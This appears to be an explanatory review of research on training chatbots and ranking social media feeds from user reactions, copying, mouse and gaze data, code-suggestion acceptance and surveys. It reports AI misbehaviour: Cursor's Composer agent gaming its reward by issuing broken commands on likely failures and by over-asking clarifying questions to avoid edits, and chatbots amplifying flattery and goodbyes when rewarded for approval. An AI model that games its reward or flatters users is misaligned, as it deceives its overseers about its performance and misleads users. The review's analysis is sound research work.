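The researchers had Claude write 3,600 conversations in which the user's last message invited a problematic answer, for example by asking Claude to validate a claim. They kept the 360 most likely to produce one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged which answers supported disempowerment. The researchers then used the preference model to select the answer it rated highest from increasingly large groups of these answers. If the preference model tended to rate disempowering answers higher, it would select them more often as the groups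 grew, because larger groups would contain more of them.

If half the answers to a prompt were disempowering, a preference model that always ranked those answers last would pick one from a group of four only when all four were disempowering, or about 6% of the time. A model that always ranked them first would pick one about 94% of the time. The standard preference model picked disempowering answers about as often as random selection would, however large the group.

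This result is better than one might expect from the thumbs data, probably because the preference model was trained to value honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness. But a neutral preference model doesn't remove a problem that the chatbot already has. The test also used artificial prompts chosen to cause trouble, and the AI judge sometimes classified similar answers differently for no apparent reason. That noise would make a real preference harder to detect, so a small bias in either direction remains possible.

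### Why more reactions would not be enough

Three faults contribute to these results, and fixing one of them would leave the others in place.

Few people react, and those who do differ from those who don't, so Meta would learn little about everyone else from another year of hearts. Statisticians can partly correct for this difference if they know enough about the people who don't react.

Such a correction would not change when people react. Even if every user reacted as the conversation ended, users would still give hearts to a warm farewell, and our tenant would still give a thumbs-up to a letter that her landlord had not yet answered. Asking later would help with the letter, but less with the false beliefs in the Claude data, because those users may still be convinced a week later.

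Training then amplifies whatever gets positive reactions. In ordinary use, the link between "bye" and hearts was harmless and affected fewer than one answer in a hundred. Once Meta rewarded the chatbot for hearts, goodbyes became almost four times as common. Even a nearly perfect measure can fail this way, because a chatbot that produces many answers and learns from the highest-scoring ones will find the cases where the measure is wrong.

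A developer can cause some of this amplification without using reactions in training. When OpenAI tested a handful of versions and released the one that users liked best, it selected for approval much as Meta's training did when it selected among four answers. Han and colleagues propose using their reward model to block any release that would reduce hearts. They would combine it with checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety, but this rule could still block an update that was less effusive and otherwise no worse.

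### Reactions as a warning

Developers have good reason to keep collecting reactions and using them to find faults. Even in its account of the April update, OpenAI says that a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong". A complaint from someone whose spreadsheet has just lost its data can reveal a problem that no test designer thought of. It can be useful even if that person isn't a typical user, because an engineer can read the conversation and check whether the fault is real.

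In a more recent OpenAI publication, *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) had AI models look for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened and then work out whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. In one case, a user asked for a macro to delete selected data, and ChatGPT, without checking what the user meant, wrote one that deleted entire rows. Conversations with worsening moods were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of the Model Spec. The method covers people who never click a reaction button. Sheahan stresses that OpenAI did not use mood as a training target.

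User reports can also supply test cases. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) reports that the new model made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than its predecessor on difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. OpenAI does not say whether these flags were thumbs-down ratings. If many of the flagged conversations were with the predecessor, the comparison is somewhat unfair to it, because users had picked out its mistakes.

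Warnings of this kind are much better at catching errors that annoy people than errors that please them. A search for worsening moods would probably miss a user who is delighted when the AI tells him he is a prophet. Rare problems are also hard to detect in sparse data. In the sample of ordinary Claude conversations, 0.076% had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, or about 760 in every million. If users reacted to one in a thousand of those, the developer would receive about one reaction from those million conversations, probably a thumbs-up.

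So a developer should investigate when complaints increase, but shouldn't release an update just because approval increases. A large jump in approval is also worth investigating, especially if it comes mostly from conversations about relationships or companionship, where Meta's hearts rose the most. Before releasing HH, OpenAI could have asked people to read a sample of the answers that users preferred and say what had improved apart from the flattery.

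## Copying, mouse movements and gaze as signs of satisfaction

Most chatbot users never leave a heart or a thumbs-up, but nearly all of them scroll, pause and move the mouse, and some copy part of an answer. Developers can record this behavior without interrupting users. Because users don't intend it as feedback, developers have to work out what it indicates about satisfaction, if anything.

### Liking an answer and acting on it

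Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, treat a copy as the product of two hidden facts about the user:

Y = Y* × T

Y is 1 if a user copied the answer and 0 otherwise. Y* is 1 if she liked the answer, and T is 1 if she was inclined to act on an answer she liked. The developer sees only Y. If she copied the answer, Y* and T are both 1, but if she didn't, she may have disliked it, had no use for a copy, or both.

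Suppose a chatbot gives 100 coding answers and 100 pieces of advice, and 80 of each satisfy the user. Satisfied users copy 40% of the coding answers, because they need the code in their own files, but only 5% of the advice, which they can read in the chat.

| | Coding answers | Advice answers |
|---|---|---|
| Liked and copied | 32 | 4 |
| Liked, but the user had no reason to copy | 48 | 76 |
| Disliked, but the user would have copied a good answer | 8 | 1 |
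| Disliked, and the user had no reason to copy | 12 | 19 |

If a developer counts every uncopied answer as a failure, the approval rate is 32% for coding answers and 4% for advice, even though users liked both equally often. The yes/no formula then gives coding answers a reward 2.4 points higher. A chatbot trained on those rewards might start giving people templates to paste when they wanted to talk something through.

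Dividing the copies by the copying rates corrects the error: 32 / 0.40 = 80 and 4 / 0.05 = 80.

A reward model learns from individual answers rather than totals, so Wang and colleagues make the correction one answer at a time. Two small neural networks, both built on top of a language model, read each prompt and answer. One estimates p, the probability that the user liked the answer, and the other estimates t, the probability that she was inclined to act. A copied answer counts as fully liked. An uncopied one counts as partly liked, with a weight of

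p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

The numerator is the chance that she liked the answer but had no reason to copy it, and the denominator is the chance of no copy for any reason. An uncopied coding answer gets a weight of 0.8 × 0.6 / 0.68, or 0.71, and an uncopied piece of advice gets 0.79. The weights for the coding answers add up to 32 + (68 × 0.71), which is 80 again. The system trains the first network on these weights as if they were labels, trains the second on matching weights for acting, and repeats the process with the new estimates.

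### Where the copying rates come from

The correction is accurate only if the assumed copying rates are accurate. If the developer assumes that satisfied users copy 10% of advice, the 4 copies imply 40 satisfied users instead of 80. If the developer assumes 4%, the estimate rises to 100. At 2%, it is 200 satisfied users out of 100, which is impossible and would therefore reveal the error.

Low copying rates also magnify the effect of chance on the estimate. The number of advice copies would typically vary by about two between batches, and each extra copy adds 20 satisfied users to the estimate.

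The obvious way to find how often satisfied users copy an answer is to ask a sample of users whether they liked it, then count how many of those who did also copied it. Wang and colleagues try to estimate both the share of users who like an answer and the share of those who copy it from copying alone. But a copying rate of 32% is equally consistent with 80% liking the answer and 40% of those copying it, or 40% liking it and 80% of those copying it. If the networks start from the second pair when the first is correct, the weight for an uncopied coding answer is 0.12, the total comes to 40 liked answers out of 100, and the procedure returns the same wrong estimate it started from.

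Wang and colleagues prove that their training objective is unbiased, meaning correct on average, but the proof assumes that the estimated probabilities behind the weights are right. Liking and acting play the same role in the formulas, so swapping them would fit the copies equally well. The networks' design or starting values may favor the right split, but the copies alone aren't enough to determine which split is right.

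The method needs two further assumptions. For any given prompt and answer, whether a user likes the answer must be unrelated to how inclined they are to act. A copy must also always mean approval. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this is false for misclicks, and it is also false for some deliberate copies, such as our tenant's if she was only checking the letter with a second chatbot. If 5 of the 20 dissatisfied coding users copy the code to find out what is wrong with it, the developer sees 37 copies and estimates more than 92 satisfied users.

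### A test with simulated copies

Wang and colleagues simulated the copying in their experiments rather than recording it from users. They took three datasets whose answers already had scores and split the scores at the median into liked and disliked. They judged each method by how well it recovered the original labels, measured by R², where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average.

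| Dataset | What stood in for liking | R² if uncopied means disliked | Best competing method | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | Helpfulness score | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | Overall score from GPT-4 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Severity of potential harm | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Most of the improvement comes from not treating a missing copy as dislike, something several older methods also avoid. This change matters most when copies are rare. On UltraFeedback, the new method beat the crude one by about 0.65 when users copied 10% of the answers they liked, and by about 0.10 when they copied 90%.

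The simulation also seems to leave out the problem that motivated the method. The chance that a simulated user acted depended only on the answer's label, so every liked answer was equally likely to be copied, whatever its topic. A harder test would make code easier to copy than advice, as in the example above.

Wang and colleagues then trained two chatbots with the resulting reward models. An AI judge rated 93% of one chatbot's responses to a set of harmful requests as safe when it was trained with their method, compared with 84% when it was trained with the crude one. This is good evidence that recovering the harm labels more accurately helps in training. The experiments don't test whether real copying reveals what people approve of.

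### Mouse paths and webcam gaze

Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, did record real behavior. They paid crowdworkers to question chatbots about topics the workers had probably heard of but didn't know well. Their website logged the mouse's position about ten times a second and used each worker's webcam to estimate where on the page the worker was looking. The dataset covers 1,336 questions from 59 workers, after the researchers removed 24 others, mainly because they summarized their conversations poorly.

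For 695 of the questions, workers saw two answers side by side and had to say which they preferred before they could ask anything else. That stated preference was used as the correct answer in the test. Because the study used behavior to predict a self-report, it can't show that behavior is the better guide. If a worker lingered over the accurate answer but chose the flattering one, a reward model would be marked correct only if it predicted the flattering one.

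A reward model that used only the text picked the preferred answer 55% of the time, barely better than chance. One that also used mouse and gaze data reached 64%, about 60 more correct predictions out of 695. Time spent on an answer and how far the worker read were among the most useful clues. Mouse data alone gave 63% and gaze data alone 61%. Chang and colleagues think mouse data helps partly because people have to move the mouse onto a long answer to scroll, and for short answers their model relied much more on gaze.

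The 64% accuracy is probably somewhat too high. Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful measurements using all the data, including the questions they later used for testing. With all the measurements included, accuracy was 61%. Some measurements also cover the moments when the worker was entering her preference. Because 27 people completed 80% of the tasks, the model may also be less accurate for people it wasn't trained on.

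The same data barely predicted how a worker would score a single answer from 1 to 5, with an R² of about 0.05. This is a serious limitation because chatbots usually show one answer at a time. A long reading time is hard to interpret without a second answer for comparison, since people reread both what they like and what confuses them.

Chang and colleagues also used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models with direct preference optimization, which makes preferred answers more likely without a separate reinforcement-learning step. GPT-4.1 mini then scored the models' answers from 1 to 10.

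| Source of the preferences used in training | Accuracy at predicting stated preferences | Average gain in the AI judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' stated preferences | Not applicable | 0.11 |
| Text only | 55% | 0.12 |
| Text, mouse and gaze | 64% | 0.19 |
| Text and mouse | 63% | 0.35 |

The largest gain came from the version without gaze, although a version with gaze predicted preferences most accurately. Chang and colleagues suspect that the gaze data were too noisy. Oddly, the models also improved more when trained on predictions of the workers' preferences than on the preferences themselves. But the training methods differed, because only the predictions came with a level of confidence, which the training used to emphasize the clearest cases. So the result doesn't show that mouse movements reflect workers' preferences better than their stated choices do.

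In a small check with 30 prompts, Chang and colleagues asked other workers to look up a claim from each answer online before judging the answer. These workers rated one model's answers higher after the model was trained with mouse and gaze data, but found no clear improvement after it was trained with text alone. They had more information than the original workers, but the training data did not come from their behavior.

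A developer would also struggle to use this reward model in the ordinary way, because it requires a mouse path as input. It can't score an answer that nobody has read, so the developer would have to show users new answers in every round of training.

### Suggestions that programmers accept or reject

Programmers give a clearer signal when a coding assistant suggests the next few lines in gray text. They press Tab to accept the suggestion, and dismiss it or keep typing to reject it. Rejecting a suggestion is more informative than not copying text, because the programmer was already writing that code.

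Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, trains on these decisions. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained the idea with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

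A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance scores 0.15 on average and one with a 10% chance scores -0.15, so the model scores best if it makes no suggestion when the chance is below 25%. The system handles more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor needs about two hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the old model showed 1,000 suggestions and programmers accepted 300, the new one would show 790 for the same work, and they would accept about 303. Rejections would fall from 700 to about 487. Programmers would benefit from fewer interruptions, but they would accept almost the same number of suggestions as before.

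GitHub trained a similar feature of its Copilot assistant on volunteers' editing sessions and an AI grader's judgments, and used acceptance only to compare versions in A/B tests. Its April release showed 17.9% more suggestions with a 10% higher acceptance rate, which implies about 30% more accepted suggestions. The November release had a 26.5% higher acceptance rate but showed 24.5% fewer suggestions, so programmers would have accepted about 4.5% fewer in total. If the aim was to supply more code, ranking the two releases by acceptance rate alone would put them in the wrong order.

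Comparing behavior and self-report with an outcome other than preference, such as time saved, is a tougher test of both. In *The RealHumanEval* (2024), Mozannar, Chen and colleagues gave 243 programmers, mostly students, 35 minutes to solve coding tasks with one of seven models or with no AI. People with the larger of two CodeLlama models spent 64 seconds less per task than people without AI, while people with the smaller one spent 10 seconds more. But programmers accepted 5% of the larger model's suggestions, compared with 9% for the smaller one, and rated the larger model less helpful. Behavior and self-report therefore both favored the smaller model, even though the larger one seemed to save more time. With about 30 people per model, several of these differences could be due to chance.

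Programmers often accept a suggestion just to see it with proper formatting, then delete it. Mozannar and colleagues therefore checked whether accepted code was still there 15, 30 and 60 seconds later. By that measure the larger model did better than the smaller one, in line with the task times. But people had accepted fewer of the larger model's suggestions, and may have picked only the best.

Acceptance also depends on the developer. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) reports that personal coding habits and the project help distinguish accepted suggestions from rejected ones. In Wang and colleagues' terms, those habits may affect T as well as Y*.

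### An agent that avoided bad scores

By March 2026 Cursor was using a similar method for Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, report that Cursor could release a new version as often as every five hours. In A/B tests, the new version's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. It was also 10.3% faster, which may explain some of the improvement.

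Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that learning from the content of users' follow-up messages improved a model's answers to short test questions but not to longer, more complex ones.

Composer learned two ways to game its reward, one of which was to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which Composer issued an invalid command to a tool, such as one for reading a file, so these failures could not lower its score. The agent's own behavior therefore created selection bias in the training data. Cursor fixed this by counting broken commands as failures.

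The other trick was harder to recognize. Part of the reward depended on the agent's edits, and Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Asking is often right, as it would have been for the chatbot that never asked about our tenant's lease. But the reward gave Composer no incentive to stop asking, so it made fewer and fewer edits until Cursor changed the reward formula.

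Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in real use, because people trying to get work done are less forgiving than a simulated test. That may be true of broken commands. But they noticed the excess questions through their own monitoring, and users who put up with an extra question would not have complained much. They also say that Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so an edit still in place after that hour would count as a success even if it caused a security problem months later.

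### Consent to being recorded

Clicking a thumbs-up is optional, but using a chatbot requires scrolling. Chang and colleagues had ethics approval and the workers' consent, stored no video and removed worker IDs before releasing the data. They warn that their results may encourage companies to track mouse or eye movements without asking. Mouse tracking is the greater practical concern because it needs no camera and mouse movements predicted preferences slightly better than gaze did.

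Coding assistants record material that may be confidential. According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the company may store code, prompts and editor actions and train on them if a user turns off Privacy Mode. On April 24, 2026, GitHub began training on data from individual Copilot accounts, including suggestions that people accept or modify, unless the user opts out. According to GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), the company doesn't train on code stored in private repositories, but its training data may include snippets that Copilot processes while someone works in one.

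Leaving the default in place is weak evidence that someone agrees with it, as with automatic enrollment in retirement plans. GitHub also excludes its business and enterprise customers. This protects their code, but the new data therefore come from people with individual accounts, whose habits of accepting suggestions may differ from those of programmers at large companies.

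## Social media feeds ranked by engagement and by what users say they value

Social media companies were ranking posts by users' behavior well before anyone trained a chatbot on copying or mouse movements. A typical feed ranks highest the posts predicted to get the most engagement, such as clicks, replies and viewing time. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm combined predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would reply to a post or spend at least two minutes on it. Users can do either without being glad they saw the post, so several research groups have asked users what they want from their feeds and compared the answers with the posts the algorithm selected.

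### Twitter's choices and its users' answers

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten posts in each person's engagement-ranked feed, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. Someone who follows angry commentators will find angry posts in both sets, so comparing the sets shows what the algorithm adds to the user's own choices.

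Participants then judged the posts from both sets, mixed together in random order. For each post, they reported what emotions the author expressed and how the post made them feel. If the post was political, they also said how partisan it was and how they now felt about their political opponents. Finally, they said whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter. The study measures user satisfaction by this last answer, which is an immediate self-report.

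| Outcome | Effect of engagement ranking, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all posts | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political posts | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader, political posts | +0.37 |
| Partisanship of political posts | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanted to see posts like it, all posts | +0.06 |
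| Wanted to see posts like it, political posts | −0.18 |

A standard deviation measures how much scores typically vary. If scores followed a bell curve, an effect of 0.75 standard deviations would mean that a random political post from the engagement-ranked feed was angrier than one from the other feed about 70% of the time. An effect of −0.18 would mean that users wanted the engagement-ranked post more about 45% of the time. The feeds therefore differed much more in anger than in how much users wanted their political posts.

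Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement-ranked feed than with a chronological one. Users' self-reports narrowly agreed with this behavior for the feed as a whole but conflicted with it for political posts. The study therefore doesn't show that Twitter users disliked what the algorithm gave them overall.

The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. Participants also had to consider every post, including ones they would normally have scrolled past. The effect on feelings about opponents may not last. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram in which changing the ranking algorithm for up to three months had no significant effect on political hostility.

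### A feed rebuilt from the answers

Milli and colleagues next simulated a feed based on what users said they wanted. They scored each post 1 for "Yes", 0 for "Indifferent" and −1 for "No", then kept the ten highest-scoring of the roughly twenty posts each person had rated, breaking ties at random.

The feed rebuilt from users' answers had less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness than Twitter's. It was also less partisan and less hostile, but almost entirely because it dropped posts from the reader's opponents and posts attacking the reader's own side. Posts attacking the other side remained about as common. Readers' feelings about their opponents did not differ significantly between the two feeds. Following users' answers might therefore make a feed more pleasant but also more one-sided.

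An earlier study of Facebook by Agan and others found the opposite pattern for groups defined by race or religion. Engagement ranking favored the user's own group more than stated preferences did. Milli and colleagues suggest that favoring one's own political side may be partly a considered preference. If that is right, giving people more time to think about their answers won't remove the favoritism.

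The tilt may also come from having so few posts to choose from. Engagement ranking had picked about half of them, and a user whose only three posts from the other side were insults could not state a preference for a civil one. A real platform could search millions of posts, but it would have to predict users' answers about them, whereas the simulation used their actual answers.

With such a coarse scale, many posts tie, so how the feed breaks ties matters a great deal. If a user says yes to four posts and is indifferent to ten, six of the ten places in her feed are filled at random from the posts she is indifferent to. When Milli and colleagues instead broke ties in favor of posts without hostility toward the other side, hostile content fell sharply and the feed no longer increased users' exposure to their own side. The feed did just as well by users' own ratings, since the change only reordered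 posts they had scored equally.

### What people actually want and what they would ideally want

A user asked "Do you want to see posts like this?" could answer as the person she is or as the person she would like to be. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) asked 898 people to rate, on a 100-point scale, how much they "ACTUALLY" wanted to read each of 52 news articles and how much they would "IDEALLY" want to.

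Both answers are self-reports, and the recommender predicted them from data that were also self-reported. People used sliders to say how likely they were to read an article now or save it for later. The experiment therefore compares two questions and can't show whether self-report or behavior is the better guide.

In the main study, 6,488 new people rated 42 of the articles, and the recommender offered each of them one of the other ten. It chose that article based on the person's predicted actual preference, based on their predicted ideal preference, or at random. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the actual and ideal recommendations would have differed.

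| Outcome | Actual | Ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Likely to use the service again (out of 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

The first row is the table's only measure of behavior, and it is an unusual one. Participants had to read something, and chose between the recommended article and one drawn at random from the ten. In the ideal group, 60% chose the random draw over the article predicted to be what they would ideally read. Everyone then read the recommended article whatever they had chosen, which let Khambatta and colleagues collect reactions from people who would have avoided it.

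The design probably exaggerates how often the two kinds of preference conflict. Khambatta and colleagues picked the ten articles partly because people's actual and ideal ratings of them differed widely. Personal finance tips did well on the ideal question and a celebrity paternity scandal did well on the actual one, but most of what appears in an ordinary feed is less clear-cut than either.

The recommender trained on ideal preferences was also better at its task than the one trained on actual preferences. When Khambatta and colleagues tested both on the people whose answers had trained them, the "ideal" article scored 14.8 points higher than the "actual" one on ideal preference, but only 4.4 points lower on actual preference. A platform with years of real clicks could predict what tempts people much better than the study's recommender did, and the gap in clicks would probably be wider.

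The reported benefits are harder to interpret than the clicks. A person who thinks she ought to read about personal finance is likely to say that an article on it left her better off, whether or not she saves more money. Nobody checked a month later whether readers had benefited. The payments were hypothetical, and almost half the people in a pilot study had said they would pay nothing. The experiment does show that people judge an article differently when asked about enjoying it than when asked about benefiting from it, and that the ideal question better predicts their judgment of benefit.

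### How longer sessions can make users worse off

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses a mathematical model to explain how a platform could serve its users badly even if it cared only about their happiness. The paper compares the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and kindly refills it. The guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away. Refilling a bowl of salad would have been fine.

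The user in the model has an impulsive side and a reflective side. Each post appeals to her impulsive side with probability p, and when it does she moves straight on to the next post without deciding anything. Otherwise her reflective side decides whether to stay. After each post, her reflective side is still interested with probability q. While it is interested, a post is worth v to her on average, and afterwards posts are worth nothing. Every post also costs her W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. If she visits at all, then on average

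posts per visit = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the part of the visit she wants, and the second covers the overrun. The numbers below use v = 2 and W = 1.

| Feed | p | q | Posts per visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.80 | 5 | 5 |
| More tempting | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 1 |
| More interesting | 0 | 0.89 | 9 | 9 |
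| More tempting still | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0, because she stops visiting | 0 |

A platform that measures only session length can't tell the second feed from the third. If it keeps making posts more tempting, her sessions grow to ten posts, and the visit is then worth nothing to her. If posts became any more tempting, visiting would leave her worse off, so she would quit "cold turkey". The platform would see engagement rise steadily and then drop to zero.

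In the model, a rule against tempting content can make a user worse off if more tempting posts are also more valuable. When v = 2 + p, for example, the user's net benefit rises from 5 to about 6.5 as p increases to 0.55, then starts to fall.

Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective side's preferences as the user's real ones. This assumption is as much moral as psychological, and Frankfurt's point that people can be capricious or mistaken about their higher-order desires applies to it. They also assume that the user foresees how much longer than intended she will stay. A user who thinks each night that she will stop after five posts would keep returning to a feed that makes her worse off, and the warning sign of a sudden departure might never appear.

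### Anchoring behavior on one explicit signal

A platform could get around this ambiguity by finding one action whose meaning is clear and using it to interpret the rest. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, did this with three days of data on the notifications that Twitter sends to recommend posts. They write V = 1 if the user values a notification and V = 0 if she doesn't, and try to estimate

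P(V = 1 | everything she did with it)

Their clear signal, which they call an anchor, is the "See less often" button. They assume that nobody presses it on a notification she values. A simplified version of the calculation for replies is

P(V = 0 | reply) = P(button | reply) / P(button | V = 0)

Suppose users press the button on 1% of all notifications, and the developer assumes that half of all notifications are unwanted. Users then press it on 2% of the unwanted ones. If they press it on 0.5% of the notifications they reply to, 0.5 / 2 = 25% of those were unwanted, so there is a 75% chance that a user valued a notification they replied to. This works even if few people press the button, just as it worked when few people copied a chatbot's answer but the developer knew the copying rate.

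The full method depends on three assumptions about the anchor. Pressing the button must be related to value whatever else the user did. It must not affect her other actions, which is plausible because it is usually the last thing she does with a notification. And once she has pressed it, knowing whether she opened the notification first must not change the estimate of the notification's value.

The estimates depended heavily on the details of the model. People often open a notification to find out what it is before they press "See less often". A version of the model that ignored this gave a 44% chance that users valued what they opened, below the starting assumption of 50%. When Milli, Belli and Hardt let opening and clicking affect the chance of pressing the button, the estimate for opening rose to 69%. In this version, the estimates were 77% for watching a video, 84% for following a link,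 93% for replying and 95% for lingering more than 12 seconds.

The 93% for replies is hard to believe. Milli, Belli and Hardt themselves point out that people reply to posts that make them angry, and the later audit found that engagement ranking favored angry political posts that users wanted less. The anchor can identify only the kinds of dislike that lead people to press the button to see less of someone, and a user may regret a long argument with a stranger without pressing it.

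The percentages also depend on the share of notifications the developer initially assumes are unwanted. If that share were 80% instead of half, the reply in the example would indicate a 60% chance that the user valued the notification. The ranking of behaviors would stay the same in this simple case, so the order is more trustworthy than the numbers.

Milli, Belli and Hardt judged the model by whether its inferences looked sensible, and revised it when the inferences did not. They recommend checking it against survey answers about what users value, but did not do so themselves. They decided against using likes as a positive anchor because people also like posts to bookmark them or to end a conversation. People also used hearts in Meta AI to end conversations.

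### Return visits as evidence of value

In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) look at when a user comes back rather than what she does during a visit. Meta had also used return visits to justify training its chatbot on hearts, but it counted only whether users returned. Agarwal and colleagues assume that a tempting session draws the user back soon or not at all, while a valuable one keeps drawing her back for longer.

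Their formula, a type of Hawkes process, gives the rate at which she visits:

visit rate = base rate + sum over past visits of (a₁b₁e^(−b₁d) + a₂b₂e^(−b₂d))

Here d is the time since a past visit, a₁ is the average number of extra visits that its temptation leads to, and a₂ is the average number that its value leads to. The effect of temptation fades at rate b₁, and the effect of value fades at the slower rate b₂.

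With b₁ = 4, b₂ = 1 and time in days, we can compare a mostly tempting session (a₁ = 0.4, a₂ = 0.1) with a mostly valuable one (a₁ = 0.1, a₂ = 0.4).

| Time since the session | Added by the tempting session (visits per day) | Added by the valuable session (visits per day) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| One day | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Two days | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Each session prompts half an extra visit on average, so they would look equal if the algorithm only counted return visits. But the timing of those visits differs, and by comparing many sessions the algorithm can learn which kinds of post lead to which pattern. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the two effects can be separated under certain conditions, given enough data.

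The method may need a great deal of data. Agarwal and colleagues tested it only on simulated visits generated from their own formula, and in one test they used about a million sessions for a single simulated user. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would take about 280 years to produce that many. The researchers suggest pooling data from similar users, which would help but would also blur individual differences. When temptation and value faded at the same rate, the method could hardly distinguish them.

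The proof also requires that the posts shown in a session do not depend on when the user visited before, but real feeds constantly use people's histories.

The main difficulty is that Frankfurt's unwilling addict also keeps coming back, and Agarwal and colleagues say that they do not model long-term addiction. Some evidence suggests that habit matters on social media. *Human bias in algorithm design* (Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment that paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The users reported greater well-being and, once free to return, used Facebook 22% less than before. Their earlier use had looked steady and loyal, but they apparently gave up some of it after a break and a chance to reconsider.

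### Asking for a verdict instead of an explanation

Since behavior is so hard to interpret, the obvious alternative is to ask people more often what they prefer. A common objection is that people are bad at explaining their own tastes. Morewedge and colleagues agree, and say this is a reason not to replace behavior with self-report altogether. But they distinguish the result of a judgment from the process behind it. A person can know that she prefers one plate of nachos to another without knowing why.

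This reply is good when the question asks only for a verdict. People can answer "Do you want to see posts like this?" without a theory of their own taste. They needed such a theory to write the instructions in the lottery experiment, where an AI described their choices better than they could. The reply is weaker for ideal preferences. Whether someone would ideally read more about personal finance depends partly on her goals, so she can't answer just by noticing how she reacts to a post.

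Morewedge and colleagues recommend training on a mixture of self-reports and behavior. They give the example of Netflix users who fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then stream lowbrow ones. Either record alone would give a misleading picture of such a user, and the platform ought to ask the user about their preferences where the two differ.

### Survey answers in live feeds

Several large platforms now show a one-question survey to a small share of users, train a model to predict the answers, and use its predictions to rank videos for everyone.

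Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey in which Meta asked users of Facebook's short-video feed, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" When Meta's existing rules for guessing people's interests counted a video as a match, users agreed only 48.3% of the time, compared with 63.2% for a model trained on the survey answers. In an A/B test with more than 10 million users, ranking that used this model increased high survey ratings by 5.4%, reduced low ones by 6.84% and increased total engagement by 5.2%.

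The Chinese video platform Kuaishou asks users "Are you satisfied with this video?" and lets them answer that they are uncertain. Li, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* that the survey appears on about 0.5% of views and that fewer than 2% of those get a response, which is at most about 100 answers per million views. To keep the behavioral data from outweighing these answers, they gave the answers their own part of the ranking model, then trained the main ranking to align with it. They report that satisfaction measures improved in live tests, and Kuaishou adopted the system.

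The survey appears only after someone has watched a video for seven seconds or reached the halfway point. This makes the answers better informed, but it excludes people who disliked the video enough to swipe away sooner. Li and colleagues support the survey's validity by showing that users who reported being satisfied also watched and interacted more than usual. But they introduced the survey because watching and interacting were unreliable signs of satisfaction, so agreement with those signs is weak evidence that the survey is valid.

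The same circularity affects *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026), which tested a correction for biased satisfaction labels on a short-video platform. Li and colleagues' system was one of the two starting points. Over seven days, the correction increased retention, viewing time, likes and comments. The paper concludes that the correction brought the ranking closer to users' true satisfaction, but those outcomes all measure engagement or retention.

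The wording of the question also matters. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared three survey questions on a large social media platform in 18 countries, with about 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each. Users said whether a video matched their interests, whether it was worth their time, or how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. The survey could appear after any video, including one the user had skipped.

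They then tried to predict whether each user would come back the next day. A model based on the user's past activity was right 78% of the time. Adding the user's answer about returning raised this to 83%. Adding the answer about whether the video was worth the user's time left it at 78%, and the answer about interests made no significant difference either.

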